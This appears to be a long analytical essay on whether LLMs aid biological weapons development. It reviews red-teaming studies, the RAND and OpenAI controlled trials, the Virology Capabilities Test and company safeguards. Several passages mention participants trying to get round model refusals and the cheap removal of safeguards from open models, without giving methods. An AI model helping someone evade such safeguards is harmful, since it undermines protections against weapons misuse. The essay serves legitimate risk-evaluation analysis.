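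1a3orn was just as critical of Gopal and colleagues' paper, which came out while 1a3orn was writing. To rebut its argument about ease, 1a3orn imagined that nobody had invented Google's search method until 2020. Researchers could then have written the same paragraph about search engines, and few people would have thought it a sufficient reason to outlaw them. 1a3orn also criticised a change to the paper. Gopal and colleagues had given the altered model extra training on virology papers, and critics pointed out that this made it hard to blame the model itself for the information it supplied. In a revised version, the researchers stated that the extra training had made no appreciable difference, but they reported no experiment to support this.

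Reading the studies themselves confirms the tracing's conclusion about the missing comparison, and one of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of its biological sources as valid. Other organisations had used the classroom exercise more carelessly. According to 1a3orn, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety cited it to support the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating the deadliest known pathogens. The researchers had said only that the chatbots pointed students to existing instructions, and that there had been no time to work through any of them.

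The charge of propaganda is weaker. It rests partly on the fact that Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement, had funded most of the organisations in the chain. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have been paying for footnotes to support a conclusion it had already reached. A researcher at another organisation it funded replied that they could recall only one case in which the foundation had asked for specific work. The foundation had also funded the employer of a researcher whose paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, on why knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. A shared funder is a reason to check the work carefully, but the studies' lack of a control group is a weakness regardless of who paid for them.

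Careful readers could already see the limits of the evidence. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a short paper for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, appeared on 6 November and drew on most of the same sources. It said that LLMs had not yet produced directly usable instructions, that existing models might offer no significant advantage over the internet, and that concern increasingly centred on future capabilities.

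### Did the critique miss its target?

Defenders of the policy paper emphasized that last point. Seger and colleagues had written that current models arguably did not pass the threshold for the most extreme risks. In a footnote, which one reader quoted in the comments under 1a3orn's essay, they stated that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. They also did not propose banning those models. They mainly recommended that developers assess the risks before releasing a highly capable model, and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. An essay about what chatbots could do in 2023 does not refute that recommendation.

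The reply corrects an unfair reading, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. In the same footnote, Seger and colleagues declined to predict how risky the next generation would be, but in the main text they called it prudent to assume that it could be dangerous enough to cause extreme harm. They quoted Anthropic's estimate of two to three years for the timing. So the argument about future models relied on the same unpublished study as the argument about current ones.

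The author later agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models. But the author thought the policy paper made factual claims about models that might be a long way off, and then asked for measures to start soon.

A researcher on the hackathon study also responded, speaking personally. The researcher agreed that a group with only a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it. The researcher also accepted that the study did not show current open models significantly increasing the risk from non-experts. The team had run the exercise partly because a demonstration would make the point clearer to a policy audience. This suggests treating the hackathon as an illustration of a belief the team already held.

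The researcher conceded nothing about the future, arguing that LLMs were becoming cheap expert tutors and that, because biology is dual-use, a model that speeds up medical research should also speed up harmful research. Anyone confident that LLMs would not help with weapons should be willing to bet that the models would have almost no effect on drug development over the next three to ten years. The researcher also answered the point about blockers from experience. As a beginner in a laboratory, the researcher had mostly needed to ask which procedure to use and how to check that it had worked, and an LLM can answer many of those questions.

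If this reply is right and the useful questions are ordinary ones about laboratory work, a closed model with good safeguards will answer them too, because students ask them every day. The essay raises this objection, which is a strong one against rules aimed only at open models but gives no reason to worry less about LLMs in general.

The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Hardly anyone argued that the chatbots of 2023 were more useful to an attacker than the internet, and several critics accepted that later models probably would be. The two sides disagreed about who had to produce evidence before governments acted, and how much evidence was needed.

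### Can secret evidence count?

The remaining reply was that the best evidence was too dangerous to publish. A staff member at SecureBio, to which several of the people who wrote up the hackathon belonged, argued that people who work on biological risk base their views partly on information they can't share. A realistic account of how a non-expert could succeed might help someone do it. Outsiders who read only the published papers would therefore find the experts' alarm puzzling.

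Withholding such material is not suspicious. But as the same person acknowledged, it also means that if somebody misreads a dangerous example, nobody else can point out the error.

When a company announces alarming results without publishing them, how much outsiders should learn depends on how often it would make the same announcement if there were no danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives an attacker significant help. If the company would report alarming results 90% of the time when the model does give such help and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 27%. If better testing cut the false alarm rate from 60% to 10%, the same announcement should raise it to about 69%.

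These numbers are invented, but the high rate of false alarms is realistic for red-teaming without a control group. Testers who spend months looking for worrying answers will usually find some, whether or not a search engine would have given the same ones. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". That is weak evidence of uplift, because people can find a chatbot's answer disquieting without knowing how easily they could have found the same information online.

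The need for secrecy justifies withholding the questions, the answers and the names of the most sensitive topics, but not how many experts took part, how they scored the answers or how often the model succeeded. Nor does it justify the lack of a control group. RAND and OpenAI both published comparisons a few months later without including instructions for making a biological weapon. The hackathon author observed that leaving sensitive details out of the paper had made it easier to add a control group afterwards, because new volunteers could not look up the answers.

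Independent review is the most obvious way to make withheld evidence more credible. The reviewers would need to see the full transcripts, have no stake in the result and be free to publish their conclusions. Gopal and colleagues offered further chat logs to readers with a legitimate interest, but kept the right to decide who qualified. In July 2023, Anthropic asked for someone to set up national security testing by impartial third parties, which would have been better still.

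Classified or private briefings are quicker, and in 2023 officials learned of secret findings mainly through them. Amodei offered one to any interested senator. A briefing can mislead if the people giving it choose the examples and nobody is there to challenge them. Casagrande's box of test tubes had the same problem. Briefings would be more useful if officials also heard about failed attempts and if government scientists repeated some of the tests with a search engine. The executive order gave the government a right to see certain companies' test results, but the companies still did the testing. Even after a good briefing, the public has to take officials' word for it unless they publish a summary of what they checked and how confident they are.

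In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and settle in advance which results would count for each side. *Propaganda or Science* recommended this for any organisation that wants new laws based on secret information, and added that the organisation should pay its critics for their time. The method would have suited this dispute well. Both sides could have agreed on a harmless stand-in task, a time limit and a comparison group with only the internet. A sceptic who had helped to choose the task could not easily have dismissed an alarming result. One round would have revealed little about future models, but repeating the study with each new generation would have shown whether the gap between the groups was growing. Anthropic had itself proposed repeated comparisons with a search engine.

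Anthropic later ran its own controlled studies. *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that in one small study of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it. Even the best plan from a participant with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Outsiders can learn more about uplift from these two findings than from anything the company published in 2023, and the findings contain nothing an attacker could use.

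## What did the first controlled studies find in 2024?

Two studies that included the control group missing from earlier work came out in January 2024. RAND announced the final results of Mouton and colleagues on 25 January, and OpenAI released its study on 31 January. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from having an LLM, which reassured many readers. But RAND's teams did slightly worse with an LLM, while OpenAI's volunteers did slightly better.

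### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, and divided them into teams of three. Each team played a group that wanted to carry out a biological attack and had to write the plan. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario specified the group's aims, target and resources.

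Twelve teams took part in the main experiment. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the researchers called LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. RAND did not name the models, to avoid giving readers a false impression of any particular product. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. The researchers suggested that every team include a strategist, somebody with relevant experience in biology and somebody who knew LLMs well. Because the participants were not novices, the main experiment shows little about how much an LLM would help a complete beginner.

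Eight judges scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four assessed the biology, and four security specialists assessed the operations. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's viability by multiplying its biological and operational scores and taking the square root. This penalises lopsided plans. For example, a plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 for both gets 3.

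| Access | Teams | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| Either LLM | 8 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower for viability than teams without one. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The best sign of a benefit was that teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher on the operational side than internet-only teams, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.14). No team produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

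Based on the chat logs, the LLMs may have helped so little because LLM A refused many detailed questions, and users of LLM B, which answered more readily, had to check its answers. LLM A's users went back to searching the web, and one of their teams said that the model "just saves time". The experiment therefore tested the models' safeguards along with their knowledge. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards, which is an important gap because Gopal and colleagues had just shown how cheaply somebody could remove them from an open model.

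Three extra teams worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. They scored only 2.12 and 1.25, although both had an LLM. No comparable team worked with the internet alone, so these scores can't show whether the LLM helped.

The third extra team consisted of people skilled at getting around safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. Its result came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and the logs did not support the conclusion that expert users can get dangerous help from a model that refuses everyone else. The team also started late, so only four judges scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team below the best of the main teams, which scored 5.11.

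Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether the team had access to an LLM. With only four teams in the control group, one unusual team could change the result considerably. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise and got the lowest score of the four. Without that scenario, the LLM teams would have trailed by about 0.6 points instead of 0.2.

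The researchers offered three possible reasons for the null result apart from the quality of the LLMs. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented anyone from writing a realistic plan, or planning such an attack may be very hard. They noted that either of the first two could have produced a null result even if LLMs were dangerous.

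### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 experts, who had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet.

Each participant had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, which covered successive stages in creating and releasing a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks, and its graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish.

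| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answered dangerous questions | Standard version with safeguards |
| Average gain in accuracy, on a 10-point scale | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness, on a 10-point scale | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations that included a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |

People with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks any easier. Scores for innovation were low in every condition. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might be partly an illusion, because LLMs produce long answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and leave it out of their answer.

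The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a different model. The results therefore can't support the contrast drawn by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and an early critic of the study, who concluded that experts "really do seem to be helped" and that non-experts were less of a worry. The students may have gained less because they knew too little to use GPT-4 well, or because their version had safeguards, which some of them spent considerable time trying to get round. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by giving some students the research version, though that would have exposed more people to dangerous information.

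The students were not typical beginners either. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI said they were more educated and experienced than it had expected. It declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Walsh criticised how OpenAI scored accuracy. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes some sense, because an early mistake would ruin the real procedure. But it also hides partial progress, the first sign one would expect if models were gradually becoming more useful.

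### Was OpenAI's result really null?

OpenAI described its gains as not statistically significant, but added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked at that measure alone. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

The discrepancy comes from the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs many tests at the usual 5% threshold will probably get some positive results by chance. The correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, a difference would have needed a p-value below 0.001 to be statistically significant.

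Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used this correction, which is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought a single test of it would have been enough, and that OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident.

Marcus is right that the correction is a poor fit for OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would give early warning of danger, and it acknowledged that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. The correction reduces false alarms by making real effects harder to detect. But nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it had chosen total accuracy as its main test before seeing the data, and the correction guards against picking out the one test that gives a significant result without it. Marcus himself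 called for a larger follow-up study with one test fixed in advance.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and the experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it on all five. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent, as coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually good biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

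He also highlighted one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference is based on only five people. If those five would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

OpenAI's study is therefore better described as weak evidence that an unrestricted model modestly helps experts than as evidence of no benefit. OpenAI similarly interpreted the results to mean that the research version may increase experts' access to information about biological threats.

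### What a null result permits

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a particular size. With 25 people in each condition and the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) That is a large effect, in which the average person with an LLM would do better than nearly 80% of the people without one.

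OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, and this lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting for 50 comparisons would raise it to more than 1.1. If, for illustration, scores had a standard deviation of two points, a two-sided test without that correction could reliably detect only gains of at least about 1.6 points, nearly twice the gain OpenAI found among the experts.

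OpenAI claimed too much when it concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The average gain was mild, but the study was small, so the true gain could easily be larger than the one observed. "At most" should refer to the largest effect that is plausible given the data, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was big enough to detect only very large effects.

RAND's study had an even smaller effective sample, because it compared twelve teams, not 36 individuals. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point in viability, and that detecting a change as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The one-point estimate is a little optimistic. Given how much the published scores varied, an observed gap of one point would only just have reached significance, so the study would have missed a true benefit of that size about half the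 time. The true benefit would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A null result should still change people's minds, by an amount that depends on the study's power. Imagine somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that an LLM gives large uplift. A study with 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate then finds nothing. If the uplift were real, the study would have missed it 40% of the time, and if there were no uplift, it would have found nothing 95% of the time. The updated probability of large uplift is

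(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

so the null result has halved this person's belief. If the study had only 20% power, it would miss a real effect 80% of the time, and the calculation becomes

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

which is hardly a change at all. A single study can do both of these things, because it may have 60% power to detect a large effect and only 20% power to detect a moderate one. People who feared that the chatbots of 2023 would transform an attacker's prospects should have become noticeably less worried in January 2024. Those who suspected a modest advantage had little reason to change their minds.

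A second null result, from an independent study with 60% power, would reduce the 15% to about 7%. But the RAND and OpenAI studies were not entirely independent. Gryphon supplied participants and two of the eight judges for the RAND study, and it wrote and graded the tasks for the OpenAI study, which Casagrande co-authored. If Gryphon had misjudged what an attacker needs to know, both studies could contain the same mistake. Gryphon is an unlikely source of false reassurance, however, since Casagrande had done as much as anybody to alarm the White House.

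The calculation above treats every null result alike, which ignores some of the evidence. In RAND's study, teams with LLMs scored slightly lower than teams without them. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. That makes it fairly unlikely that these models, with their safeguards in place, would have turned a bad plan into a workable one. In OpenAI's study, experts with model access scored higher than those without it, so that result should not make a modest benefit seem less likely and might reasonably make it seem more likely.

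Larger samples help only if the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. Hong and colleagues later recruited about 75 people per group to get 90% power, but the study had much less power than that because so few participants finished the core tasks.

### How "no measurable change" became "do not increase the risk"

Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between plans written with and without LLMs, but wrote at the end of their report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Descriptions of the finding became firmer as it reached a wider public, and RAND itself was responsible for much of the change.

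RAND's abstract stated that using existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The word "measurably" reminded readers of the study's limits, but the sentence was about the risk of an attack, whereas the judges had scored only plans. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) went further. It omitted "measurably" and said the results suggested that the LLMs of the day "do not increase the operational risk" of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups, and that they were not capable of helping to plan one. It added that research should continue as the technology developed.

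The report itself had contributed to this. Its key findings included the claim that attack planning was beyond the "capability frontier" of existing LLMs, which is more than a comparison of twelve teams can establish. The report cautioned in the same list that it had not measured how far beyond the frontier such planning was. Mouton was also careful in public, and the news site DailyAI quoted him as saying that today's failure to close the knowledge gap did not rule out future success.

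OpenAI's result changed in a similar way when it was reported. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said in its headline that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search", then reported that the model was barely more helpful than the web. OpenAI had found a small gain that it could not confirm, which is different from finding that the two were equal.

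In March 2024, Walsh objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's statement about risk might be overstated because the study covered only planning. He made a similar point about OpenAI's study, which tested only access to information.

This objection doesn't show that the risk was higher than RAND suggested. Mouton and colleagues expected laboratory work to be harder than planning, so a better plan might have made little difference. But LLMs that didn't improve a plan could still help someone in a laboratory, for instance by suggesting why an experiment had gone wrong. Neither study tested that kind of help. Their results supported conclusions about plans and written answers, but any claim that LLMs did or didn't raise the risk of attack needed further assumptions.

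### A lesson in premature regulation?

In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, drew a political conclusion from the two studies. Its *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* described an "about-face" by scientists and technology companies. ITIF argued that experts had warned in 2023 that LLMs would make bioterrorism easy, and that legislators had cited the danger in calling for a new federal agency to oversee AI. Some experts had even wanted to ban open-source LLMs. According to ITIF, closer study then led experts to conclude that LLMs did not significantly help malicious actors. ITIF thought the early proposals would have seriously stifled innovation without solving the biosecurity problem. It preferred to strengthen existing biosecurity rules that apply regardless of the technology used.

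There was less of a reversal than ITIF suggested. ITIF said that RAND's final report essentially reversed the tone of its preliminary one, but the preliminary report had left the practical effect of LLMs to future research. The final report therefore answered an open question rather than contradicting an earlier finding. The people ITIF quoted as alarmed were also mostly different from those it quoted as reassuring.

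OpenAI is the main exception, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for regulation and its researchers then found little uplift. But ITIF quoted Altman as concerned about models "that could help create novel biological agents", and OpenAI's study covered only known threats, so it did not test that concern. The result is still mildly relevant, because OpenAI said it expected models to speed up access to information about known threats before they could help with new ones.

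ITIF also left out the words "at this time" when it quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body set up by Congress. The commission had written in January 2024 that "at this time" LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of somebody creating a bioweapon. Peppin and colleagues, who were also sceptical of the alarm, kept the qualification when they quoted the sentence.

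ITIF's case is much stronger against particular proposals than against policy attention in general. A ban on open LLMs in 2023 would have done immediate harm that was hard to reverse, and its supporters had no controlled evidence that the models then available helped anyone with biological weapons. The two studies made such a ban look likely to do more harm than good. They are a much weaker argument against requiring tests of future models and reports of the results, because that requirement would produce the sort of evidence ITIF wanted policymakers to wait for. ITIF's preference for rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, such as DNA synthesis screening, is sensible whichever side is right about LLMs.

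### Peppin and colleagues ask for the whole chain

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in December 2024 and reached a more careful sceptical conclusion. They asked whether researchers had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk and good methods for testing it. They found the studies immature, often speculative, and not always open about their methods. They considered biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

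The review covered four red-teaming studies of LLMs: the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's study, OpenAI's study and Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's study shows how little outsiders could learn from some company reports. Peppin and colleagues wrote that it found "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance, and could not say how many people had taken part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's 2024 assessment as a controlled trial with 30 experts and no significant uplift. Both descriptions fit a small gain that was not statistically significant, but they give rather different impressions.

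Peppin and colleagues mainly recommended studying the whole chain from a malicious idea to actual harm. They knew of no experiment connecting better access to information with success at any later stage. Without one, nobody could tell how much more likely an attack had become, even if written plans clearly improved. They also wanted policymakers to stop relying on tests that lacked a sound theory or rigorous methods, and to avoid requiring them.

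The recommendation is right about what the evidence lacked, but it would be a bad precondition for taking any action. Nobody can ethically run the whole chain as an experiment. Researchers can test harmless substitutes for some stages but must estimate the rest, so a sceptic will always be able to point to a gap in the evidence. If a model clearly improved performance at a stage where earlier attackers had failed, that would be a good reason for precautions even if nobody had measured the other stages.

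Several of the reviewers, including Peppin, worked for companies that develop LLMs, so they had an interest in the outcome, just as Anthropic and OpenAI had in the outcomes of their own studies. Although some people cite the review as a debunking, the reviewers wrote that dismissing the possibility that AI could increase biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they asked for continued testing of each new generation of models.

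### The reply that the studies tested the wrong models

RAND's LLMs and OpenAI's standard GPT-4 dated from mid-2023, but Amodei had forecast what their successors would do. ITIF quoted him as talking about "the next few years", so his testimony is an odd example of a fear disproved by two studies of existing models. Marcus made the same point about OpenAI's study, arguing that results for GPT-4 could not show that GPT-5 would be safe.

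The reply defends the forecast but not claims about the models of 2023, such as Amodei's statement that they could partly fill in steps that people could not look up. Mouton and colleagues read all the chat logs and found several troubling answers, but these generally repeated what was already online, and none gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage. The RAND and Anthropic tests aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic had tested a version without the monitoring that ordinary users faced. But RAND tested whether LLMs helped more than the internet alone, which Anthropic had left to its experts' judgement.

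The results also cast some doubt on Anthropic's forecast, which was based on a small present effect that was growing quickly. If the effect was smaller than Anthropic believed, it would probably reach a dangerous level later. How much later depends on the rate of growth, which can't be determined from two studies of models from the same summer.

Somebody could give the same reply after every null result, because a better model will always be on the way. The people making the forecast therefore need to say which future result would count against them. OpenAI's plan to repeat its tests on later models was a good start, and the company did eventually raise its assessment. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that it classified a later system, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. But in January 2024 OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an improvement in people's answers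 would be dangerous. It had used a score of 8 out of 10 as a provisional threshold for concern, but could not say what reaching that score would mean for somebody trying to build a weapon.

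## What did later benchmarks and company tests show?

When OpenAI finished its January 2024 study, it did not know what score should cause concern. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025 by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, offered a simpler standard by comparing models with working virologists on the same questions. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts.

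Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger biological safeguards on new models. Each company acted because it was no longer confident that its model couldn't help a novice make a weapon, although neither had shown that its model could provide such help.

### How the virology test worked

The developers wrote the test's 322 questions with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the project, many questions came from niche problems the virologists had run into in their own experiments. Many included an image as well as text, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. For the human comparison, experts answered questions from their own subfields that they had not helped write or review.

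Ho and Berg explain that each question in the version used for the human comparison lists several statements, and a candidate must pick every correct one and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements and mistakes are independent. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who judges each correctly 85% of the time will get it right about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how o3 could double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each judgement.

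The experts' low average also doesn't mean that virologists fail at most of their work, since in a laboratory they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. Ho and Berg add that some of the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

Older models did well too. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. (It puts o3 in the 95th percentile, slightly above the usual figure.) The public could already use all three older models in 2024. If access to a model that outscores a typical virologist on these questions were enough to make a novice dangerous, the danger existed before anyone measured it. AI Frontiers more or less accepts that conclusion, and calls it sobering that nobody had discovered the risks of existing models sooner. The alternative is that a high score matters less in practice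 than it appears to.

### What the test leaves out

The VCT gives a model a clearly written problem and a list of possible answers. A novice working alone would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, know which details mattered and describe them accurately, and would then have to carry out the advice by hand. The test does not cover any of these steps or obtaining equipment and materials. In Jefferson and colleagues' terms, it tests weak tacit knowledge but not somatic tacit knowledge.

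The VCT's developers also excluded explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published with a new AI model in November 2026, therefore describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Even so, Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative about real biological risk than the two other benchmarks that companies used most. One of those, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often reads like a science quiz, perhaps because its designers built it for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge. In part of the other, LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the designers have inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

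AI Frontiers claimed far more than the VCT can support when it said that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It argued that only a few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions use LLMs, so if all those users gained a virologist's skills, the chance of someone deliberately releasing a pathogen would rise enormously. This argument assumes that each user would gain all of a virologist's skills, including the physical ones, and that lack of skill was what was stopping the few who want to cause harm, but the VCT tests neither assumption.

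The commentary's practical advice holds up better because it doesn't depend on risk having already risen by orders of magnitude. The commentary recommended that companies restrict the most sensitive virology help by default and let vetted scientists apply for fuller access. It also urged companies to start building safeguards before a test came back positive, because the work takes months.

Companies kept using the VCT, though not always in the same form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results only for the questions without images, which made up 107 of the benchmark's 279 questions at the time. Experts score 21.1% on that subset. A model's score on it can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8% on the earlier, full test.

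### How two companies changed position

OpenAI was the first company to change what it said about the risk. In February 2025, when it released a research tool called deep research, it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In other words, the models could not do so yet, but OpenAI expected the next ones might.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and turned on the safeguards it had prepared for that level. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

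Anthropic had taken the same step two months earlier. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need the third level of protection in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that a model in the near future might. So it began preparing the safeguards, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with them. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

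Anthropic's new safeguards were fairly narrow. Classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations in real time, blocked certain requests and answers about weapons. Anthropic aimed to prevent extended help with a whole weapons project and did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also added more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, since a thief could run it without the classifiers.

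Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, set out the tests behind the decision. These included expert red-teaming, virology questions, tests of general laboratory knowledge and a written trial with human participants. The trial is the closest of these to direct evidence of uplift.

### What a 2.53-fold improvement means

The participants in Anthropic's trial wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Ho and Berg give the internet-only baseline as 25%, so the score with Claude was

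2.53 × 25% ≈ 63%

The 63% was a share of the marks available for a written plan, not the share of plans that would have worked. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail. Even the best plan in Anthropic's trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had contained such errors.

A ratio is also hard to interpret without its baseline. A 2.53-fold improvement on a baseline of 2% would bring people only to about 5%, but on Anthropic's baseline it was a gain of 38 percentage points. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts with an unrestricted GPT-4 gained 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy, or about 9 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different tasks, participants and marking schemes, but it suggests that models had become considerably more useful for this kind of written work.

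Ho and Berg found Anthropic's threshold hard to interpret. The company had said that a fivefold improvement would indicate "significant additional risk", but a fivefold improvement on 25% would be 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, nobody could have reached the threshold. The threshold would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

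The marking scheme might contain dangerous information, which would justify keeping it private. But the range of possible scores is very unlikely to help an attacker, and without it outsiders couldn't tell how close the model had come to the threshold.

Taken at face value, the trial's result was well below the level that Anthropic had said would indicate significant risk, but the company added the safeguards anyway. It admitted in the system card that it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translates to the real world. It had also paid for longer studies of laboratory skill.

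### Who has to prove what?

"We cannot rule this out" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown this". Two companies could agree that the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model gives novices dangerous help, yet make different decisions about releasing it. A company that waits for proof of danger will release the model as usual, while one that wants proof of safety will add safeguards first.

In 2024 sceptics such as ITIF and Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof mostly on those giving the warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic took on that burden itself, under a policy that required stronger protection unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a capability threshold.

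Anthropic's decision was therefore compatible with the findings of 2024. RAND and OpenAI did not detect a significant benefit in small studies of older models, and a company could not have relied on such studies to rule out danger.

The change in the burden of proof is only part of the explanation. The test results had also become more worrying, though they did not demonstrate danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed only three months earlier. According to the system card passage quoted by Ho and Berg, clearly ruling out the risk was not possible for Claude Opus 4 "in the way it was for every previous model".

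Once models outperform experts on the available benchmarks, companies can no longer use those benchmarks to prove that a model is safe, so a requirement for such proof keeps the safeguards on until someone invents a better test. The requirement also does nothing about companies that don't test for biological risk. Ho and Berg examined eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had tested their models for it. Anthropic looked the most alarming because it published the most, reporting ten kinds of test for Claude Opus 4 while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

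### Weak evidence and a reasonable precaution

Ho and Berg could call the evidence of danger weak and still defend Anthropic's precautions because the tests were also poor evidence of safety.

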